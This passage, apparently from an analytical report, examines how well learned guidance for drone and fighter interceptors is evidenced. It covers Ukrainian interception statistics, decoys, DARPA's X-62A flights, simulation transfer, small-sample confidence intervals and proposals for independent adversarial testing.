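The nearest public cases are trials, such as one reported in *Aerial To Aerial Interception*, a code release from Delft University of Technology, on a drone system that hunts insect pests. A controller trained by reinforcement learning caught 95.6% of virtual moths, while the system's existing controller caught 80.0%. Such comparisons of learned and existing control on the same real hardware are rare, although the moths were simulated and presumably weren't learning to escape. In the same project, policies that commanded thrust and rotation rates lost the least performance when moved from simulation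 to the real drone, and policies that commanded accelerations did not transfer.

Seapower reports a live flight by the drone manufacturer General Atomics in which a reinforcement learning agent changed its path to chase or avoid adversaries, using tracks from infrared sensors. A company executive called the flight "a tremendous success", but the report does not give the number of attempts.

### Counting interceptions

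Several published figures look like hit rates for Ukraine's interceptor drones, and two in Military Times' *Novel interceptor drones bend air-defense economics in Ukraine’s favor* (2026) seem to conflict. Ukraine's commander-in-chief said that interceptor drones flew about 6,300 sorties in February 2026 and destroyed more than 1,500 Russian drones, or about 24 for every 100 sorties. President Zelensky had earlier put the average success rate above 60%.

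Neither official defined the rate, so both could be right. A sortie that never finds a target counts as a failure in the first calculation but may not count at all in the second, and several interceptors may chase the same drone.

Another pair of figures is harder to reconcile. Главком quotes Fedorov as saying that interceptors destroyed more than 33,000 enemy drones in March, twice as many as in February. That implies a February total of roughly 16,500, about eleven times the commander-in-chief's figure. Fedorov may have been counting many small battlefield drones that the commander-in-chief left out, but neither report says so.

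A further figure, from The Insider, a Russian investigative outlet, is that interceptor drones shoot down as many as 45% of targets.

| Published figure | What it seems to measure | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| 24%, calculated from Military Times | Drones destroyed per sortie, February | How many sorties found a target |
| Over 60%, Military Times | Average success per interceptor | What counts as an attempt |
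| One in three, Military Times | Interceptor drones' share of all aerial targets destroyed | How many targets got through |
| Up to 45%, The Insider | Share of targets shot down | Period, and which targets |
| 33,000 in March, Главком | Total destroyed by interceptors | Types of drone, number of sorties |

None of these figures separates AI-assisted interceptions from piloted ones. Even if one did, the comparison would be difficult because crews choose when to use automatic homing. They might prefer it when the target is easy to see, which would make the software look more effective than it is. They might also use it when bad weather or radio jamming makes manual flight difficult, which would make it look less effective. РБК-Украина lists both conditions as reasons to use automatic homing.

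### Decoys in combat and in missile-defence tests

Decoys make up about a third of the drones in Russia's mass attacks, according to a Ukrainian estimate reported by Military Times. Russia sends these cheap foam and plywood models to use up interceptors and overload drone detection systems. At February's average of about 4.2 sorties per kill, shooting down 100 decoys would take around 420 sorties.

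Decoy drones work differently from the decoys in most simulations, which mislead the seeker in the last seconds of flight. A decoy drone succeeds if the defence sends an interceptor after it, even if the interceptor steers perfectly and hits it.

Decoys also distort the published interception rates. *Are interceptor drones Ukraine's best option against Russia?* (Kunyzkyj, 2025) gives a single total of 3,681 attack drones and decoys launched in the first 20 days of June 2025. In a hypothetical attack by 300 drones, 100 of them decoys, a defence that shoots down 270 has an interception rate of 90%. If the 30 that got through were all armed, it stopped only 85% of the armed drones, but if they were all decoys, it stopped every armed one.

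In LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток уже неможливо* (2026), an interview about autonomous drones, the interviewee argues that an attacker facing one real ground vehicle and nine dummies has the same problem whether software or a person steers the drone. He says good recognition software identifies objects much better than people do, and that dummies help in some situations but are not a complete defence because developers can retrain a model quickly.

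Learned recognition has the advantage that it can be retrained, but only after somebody has recorded and labelled the new dummy. Until then the dummy may fool the software every time. The interviewee also gives no figures for how well the software performs.

Public reports don't include figures on how often AI-assisted interceptors have locked onto a decoy while an armed drone was in view. Those would be the most relevant figures for this subject, but the manufacturers and air forces that might know them have little reason to publish them.

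Long-range missile defence has a longer history of live tests, but official reviewers, including JASON in 2010, have repeatedly questioned how realistic the decoys in those tests were. The Pentagon's operational test office has for years judged the system that protects the US mainland able to stop small numbers of missiles that use simple countermeasures. In 2016 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that flight tests had not shown that the system could defend the country. In 2025 the American Physical Society, the main professional body of US physicists, concluded that most of the main problems of long-range missile defence, including telling warheads from decoys, were unsolved and that many would probably remain so for at least 15 years.

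These interceptors don't use learned guidance, but tests of interceptors that did would face the same difficulty. Testers have to build the decoys themselves and can only guess what an opponent would build. A test proves little if the decoy is too easy to beat, and if the decoy does defeat the interceptor, the result is a military secret.

### Learned pilots in a real fighter

The largest aircraft that learned agents have flown in mock combat are fighters. DARPA, the US military's research agency, began its Air Combat Evolution programme in 2019 to develop AI that pilots would trust in a dogfight, a close-range fight between aircraft. A dogfight differs from an interception because the aircraft has to survive and can try again after a failed pass. But the agents face an opponent who manoeuvres against them, and the programme has moved them from a simulator to a full-size jet.

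In simulation, the agents beat human pilots five times out of five, according to Defense News' *US Air Force stages dogfights with AI flown fighter jet* (2024). Nobody had yet trained them to follow safety rules, such as the limits that keep a pilot from breaking the aircraft, so they could fly in ways the Air Force would never permit in a real contest.

The first flights took place in December 2022 on the X-62A, a heavily modified F-16 that can imitate the handling of other aircraft. Three companies and a university laboratory each flew their own algorithms. DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) explains that the adversaries and weapons were still simulated and that a safety pilot was on board. The programme manager, Ryan Hefron, reported no major problems. He noted "some differences compared to simulation-based results" but did not describe them.

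For two weeks in September 2023, the X-62A flew against a real F-16 flown by a human pilot. The tests began with defensive flying and moved on to nose-to-nose passes, with the two jets as close as 2,000 feet (about 600 m). Two pilots in the X-62A's cockpit watched the systems and switched between agents, but never had to take over.

The X-62A's engineers made more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software over 21 test flights, according to Edwards Air Force Base, where the tests took place. FLYING's *DARPA Achieves Major Breakthrough with AI-Controlled Aircraft* reports that the team retrained the AI daily, updated the flight control laws overnight and reprogrammed the aircraft for the next morning. The Air Force Research Laboratory describes this speed as a strength of the X-62A, whose safety system lets a team fly a revised agent within hours.

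Daily retraining is a sensible way to develop an agent, but it limits what the 21 flights can show about transfer from simulation. The public accounts don't separate changes to the learned agents from changes to the software around them, so readers can't tell how much of the behaviour learned in simulation remained. The results also come from many successive versions, so they are better evidence of the engineers' ability to correct problems than of how well any one policy performs.

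Officials declined to say how often the X-62A beat the F-16. Hefron told reporters that the purpose was to demonstrate safe testing. The evidence for that is good, since the aircraft flew aggressively near another jet without an accident, but it doesn't show whether the five-to-nil record in simulation carried over to real flight.

More recent flights have come closer to an interceptor's task. In April 2026 the X-62A used its own infrared sensor to steer towards a live T-38 jet. Earlier tests had used simulated target data. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports 27 AI-controlled intercepts in eight flights. An intercept here meant flying into a tactical position relative to the T-38. The company doesn't say how many attempts failed, whether the T-38 tried to escape, or whether anything else in the sky could have confused the sensor. EIN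 Presswire's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*, a press release on the same month's tests, says the team also tested stricter safety rules to stop an agent from exceeding limits set by its users.

The programme has since moved beyond a single special aircraft. DARPA (2026) announced in July that an AI agent had flown a standard F-16 fitted with a conversion kit, with a pilot who could take control by flipping a switch. According to Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge* (2026), AI systems now routinely fly mock dogfights within visual range, and the next step is combat at longer range. James Valpiani, who then ran the work at DARPA, said that "many hard questions remain" about how well combat AI performs and how far people can trust it in real warfare.

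### What the simulator leaves out

Engineers can check a simulator's physics against flight data, as several of the drone groups did, but they can't easily check its model of the enemy. Most of the interceptor studies simulate no decoys or defence missiles, and in the rest, the researchers decided how the decoys or missiles behave.

War also produces countermeasures that a researcher might not think to include in a simulation. Russia has fitted some drones with lights meant to blind interceptor pilots and armed others with air-to-air missiles to shoot back, according to a Ukrainian radio expert cited by Military Times.

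A simulated experiment gives an idea of how much performance can suffer when training doesn't vary one assumption. *BVR Sim* (2026), a simulator for long-range air combat, uses a policy to make tactical decisions and a separate controller to turn them into aircraft movements. The researchers trained a policy on one fighter model against an opponent with fixed rules, and it won 53% of 960 engagements. They then put the policy in other simulated fighters without further training.

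| Aircraft | Controller adjusted to the aircraft | Controller left at the original settings |
|---|---|---|
| Original fighter model | 53% | 53% |
| Second model | 22% | 2% |
| Third model | 80% | 0% |

On the third model, the same frozen policy won 80% of its engagements or none, depending only on the controller beneath it. The policy's 53% score in training would not have predicted either result. The paper cautions that only combined totals from an older experiment survived, so it can't show how much the results would vary if the researchers trained the policy again, but a drop from 80% to zero over 960 engagements is too large to be noise.

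The researchers could measure this failure because they were comparing two simulations. An interceptor's developer can also compare the simulated airframe with the real one, but has no real enemy to test against until a war begins.

### How few flights there are

Small samples leave a great deal of room for luck. Take the Delft aircraft, which succeeded in three of six engagements with a real target. A common way to state the uncertainty is a 95% confidence interval, calculated by a method that captures the true rate in about 95% of repeated experiments. Wilson's version, which suits small samples fairly well, keeps every true rate p that satisfies

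(0.5 − p)² ≤ 1.96² × p(1 − p) / 6

Here, 0.5 is the observed hit rate and 6 is the number of attempts. Solving for p gives a range from about 19% to 81%, or 12% to 88% with a more cautious method. The interceptor's true hit rate could plausibly be as low as one in five or as high as four in five.

A perfect record is also weaker than it looks. Suppose an interceptor hits 30 times out of 30. If its true failure rate is f, the probability of seeing no failures is (1 − f)³⁰. Setting this to 5% gives

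f = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) ≈ 0.095

An interceptor that fails nearly 10% of the time would still get through 30 trials without a failure about one time in 20. Testers would need 299 successes in a row to be 95% confident that it fails less than 1% of the time.

In September 2026, Brave1 and the Ukrainian defence ministry tested homing modules from seven companies on moving ground vehicles, according to РБК-Украина. Each drone had to lock on from more than 500 m away and hit without help from its pilot, and it passed if it hit at least twice in three attempts. Six companies passed. With only three attempts, a buyer could accept a poor drone or reject a good one. A drone that hits with probability p on each attempt passes with probability 3p² − 2p³, so one that hits 40% of the time would pass 35% of the time, and one that hits 80% of the time would fail about one time in ten.

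The seven companies' results are more informative together. If every module hit only half the time, there would be about a 6% chance of six or more passes out of seven, so the typical module probably does better than that. The test works reasonably well as a first screen, but it gives little information about any single company's hit rate and none about performance against evasive aircraft, since the targets were on the ground.

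Comparing two guidance methods in flight takes even more trials. If one method's true hit rate is 70% and the other's is 50%, a team would need roughly 90 flights with each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard. The largest flight experiment on learned interceptors described above had 42 flights in total, divided among several pursuers and evaders.

These calculations also assume that the trials are independent. Six flights on one afternoon share the same wind, light, pilots and target, so they carry less information than six flights on different days against different crews.

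### Different criteria, staged tests and secrecy

A simulated hit and a live hit often mean different things. Hit criteria in simulations range from 25 cm to 3 m, while a combat report may count any drone that did not arrive. NV's *Ukrainian air defenses down record 84% of Russian jet Shahed drones* (2026) reports a one-day figure for drones that Ukraine "shot down or jammed". That figure counts jammed drones as successes for the defence, although no interceptor hit them.

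The reported interception rate depends on the period as much as on the criterion. The 84% covers a single day, 30 September. N1's *Ukrajinci razvili novi dron za borbu protiv najbržih ruskih letjelica* quotes Zelensky as saying that Ukraine had downed only 55% of jet-powered drones that month. Both figures may be correct, so an official could cite whichever one supported their case.

Staged tests are also selective, because organisers choose a target and conditions that give the system a fair chance and invite reporters when they expect it to work. SkyFall's replica drone flew as its operators intended and did not try to escape. SkyFall also can't fly enough replicas to train its software fully, so it depends on recordings of real interceptions. Ukraine now shares more than two million hours of combat drone footage with allied governments and companies (Ritters, 2026, *Ukraine is now the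 world's AI war lab*). That footage should help recognition software a great deal, but it can't replace tests against a target that reacts.

Companies and air forces keep many failures secret. A company may announce 27 intercepts but not its failed attempts, and an air force has good reasons not to tell an enemy what defeats its interceptors. The public record therefore probably makes interceptors look more effective than they are, though outsiders can't estimate by how much.

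### The opponent changes after seeing the system

By spring 2026 Ukraine was stopping more than 90% of propeller-driven attack drones. Russia then switched to faster, jet-powered ones. Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi (2026), in *A war of drones*, count about 350 jet-drone launches in June and 1,500 in July, and N1 gives 2,800 for August. Ukraine's interception rate for Russian drones began to fall in June. Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine intercepting more Russian Geran-4 jet-powered drones, General Staff says* puts the rate for one jet-powered type at nearly 60% over three months, compared with about 95% earlier for conventional drones.

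These rates cover all of Ukraine's air defences, including fighter jets and guns, so they don't measure the performance of interceptor drones, let alone of learned guidance. Much of the drop is probably physical, or in game theory terms, a fall in the value of the game. A slower interceptor can't catch a faster target however well it steers, and the new interceptor that N1 describes still had a human pilot.

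A measured interception rate can quickly become out of date because the attacker chooses the mix of drones. If Russia launched 6,000 drones a month and Ukraine stopped 95% of the conventional ones and 60% of the jet-powered ones, the overall rate would be 93% with 350 jet-powered drones in the mix and 79% with 2,800, although the defence would perform equally well against each type in both cases.

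Robert Brovdi, who commands Ukraine's drone forces, calls such changes "windows of opportunity" in an interview reported in the news article *Ukraine is already successfully intercepting ’Shahed’ drones*. One side gains a new technology, and the other usually finds an answer within weeks or months. A year-long test programme could therefore end after the targets it tested an interceptor against have gone out of use.

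### Why more trials against the same opponent do not help

More trials against one type of evader reduce uncertainty only about the hit rate against that type. If an interceptor hits the evader 950 times in 1,000, its true hit rate is very probably between 93% and 96%, and a million trials would fix the figure almost exactly. The hit rate against a different type could still be anything from zero to 100%.

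A claim about future engagements needs an extra assumption about how many of them will resemble the tests. Suppose that a share w of real engagements match the tested kind and nothing is known about the rest. The overall hit rate then lies between

0.95w and 0.95w + (1 − w)

If w is 0.6, the range runs from 57% to 97%. More testing of the same kind would make the 0.95 estimate more precise but would not change w, which accounts for almost all of the width of the range. An opponent who learns the interceptor's weaknesses will also try to make w as small as possible.

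A simulated hit rate can be precise but uninformative about real interceptions. With 5,000 engagements, the statistical error on a 70% hit rate is a little over one percentage point. That error covers only the uncertainty about how the policy performs in the simulator.

Testing against several different opponents is better, but it doesn't fully solve the problem. A policy that does well against 20 evaders drawn at random from some population will probably do well against another drawn the same way. But an enemy will look for the evader that defeats the policy instead of picking one at random. To estimate the hit rate against such an enemy, testers have to search for that evader too.

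### What better evidence would contain

The first requirement is an adaptive opponent that had no part in training. A separate team that did not see the training would receive the simulator and the frozen policy, then train evaders, decoy releases and defence missiles against that policy. The team would report the hit rate against its best opponent at several points in the search, such as after one million, ten million and 100 million steps. If the hit rate was still falling at the end, readers would know that the worst case was lower than the last reported figure.

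Testers could then try the opponent's few best tactics in a hardware-in-the-loop test, where the interceptor's real seeker, computer and autopilot sit in a laboratory and respond to a simulated scene. This catches errors that a pure simulation tends to miss, such as delays. An engineer quoted in Главком's survey says that a delay of a few tens of milliseconds can cause a miss, because the interceptor drifts several metres in that time. The Delft group did something similar in the air by flying against a virtual target. The method still depends on how realistic the scene is. If the projected decoy doesn't look like a real one to the seeker, using real hardware won't correct that.

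Before the first live flight, the team would write down what counts as a hit, how many attempts it will make, how it will treat attempts that a safety pilot interrupts, and which version of the software will fly, a practice medical researchers call preregistration. The KTH group had a good reason to widen its capture radius for real drones, and the Delft group had little choice but to judge some near passes from video. But both decisions affected the success count, and readers can't know whether the researchers would have made the same decisions if the results had looked different. The Ukrainian homing test did well in this respect, using the same scenario and pass mark for all seven companies. A similar test of interceptors would also need evasive targets.

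Independent testers, often called a red team, would be most useful for choosing the opponents an interceptor is tested against, because a manufacturer tends to test against the threats it designed for. The red team should be free to try simple, unimpressive tactics, since the most effective evader in the Toulouse group's large arena just hovered. It would also need a budget, a reward for finding failures, and the authority to report them directly to the buyer.

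A defence ministry could publish useful results without revealing which tricks worked. It could release the number of attempts, the definition of a hit, the computation used to search for tricks and the interceptor's remaining hit rate. An opponent would learn that weaknesses exist, but it would assume that anyway.

### The case for relying on simulation

Developers reply that live tests can't cover the cases that matter and that only simulation can do so affordably. The cost argument is strong for missiles. Military Times gives the price of one advanced air-defence missile as more than $3 million. The 299 trials without a failure needed to show that the failure rate is below 1% would cost about $900 million in missiles alone, against a single type of target. A team would need about 3,000 launches to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure of a kind that occurs in one engagement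 in 1,000.

The argument is much weaker for interceptor drones. They cost $3,000 to $5,000 each, so 299 of them would cost between $0.9 million and $1.5 million, plus the targets and crews. Ukraine flies many more sorties than that every month, and careful records and consistent definitions are in shorter supply than flights.

Simulation is also safer. An agent that has never flown might crash or hit something it shouldn't, so it is reasonable to require thousands of simulated flights before the first real one. The X-62A programme trained its agents in simulation first, and an official quoted by the Air Force Research Laboratory said it was then "critical that we fly these agents" to check the difference between the simulator and live flight.

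A simulator also covers only the rare cases that its designers or its search methods can generate. It can produce an unusual gust or an awkward approach angle many times, but it won't produce a false detection if the simulated camera can't make one. The Delft policy first encountered a false detection in real flight.

Simulation is more convincing when it finds a weakness than when it finds none, partly because a few live flights can confirm a serious weakness. If a search in the simulator finds a manoeuvre that defeats the interceptor nearly every time, the team might fly it five times and see the interceptor miss all five. With p as the probability of a miss, setting p⁵ to 5% gives p ≈ 0.55, so the team can conclude at the 95% level that the manoeuvre makes the interceptor miss more than half the time. If the search finds nothing and the interceptor hits its target in all five flights,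 a failure rate of up to 45% is still possible at the same confidence level, and that limit applies only to the opponent used in those flights.
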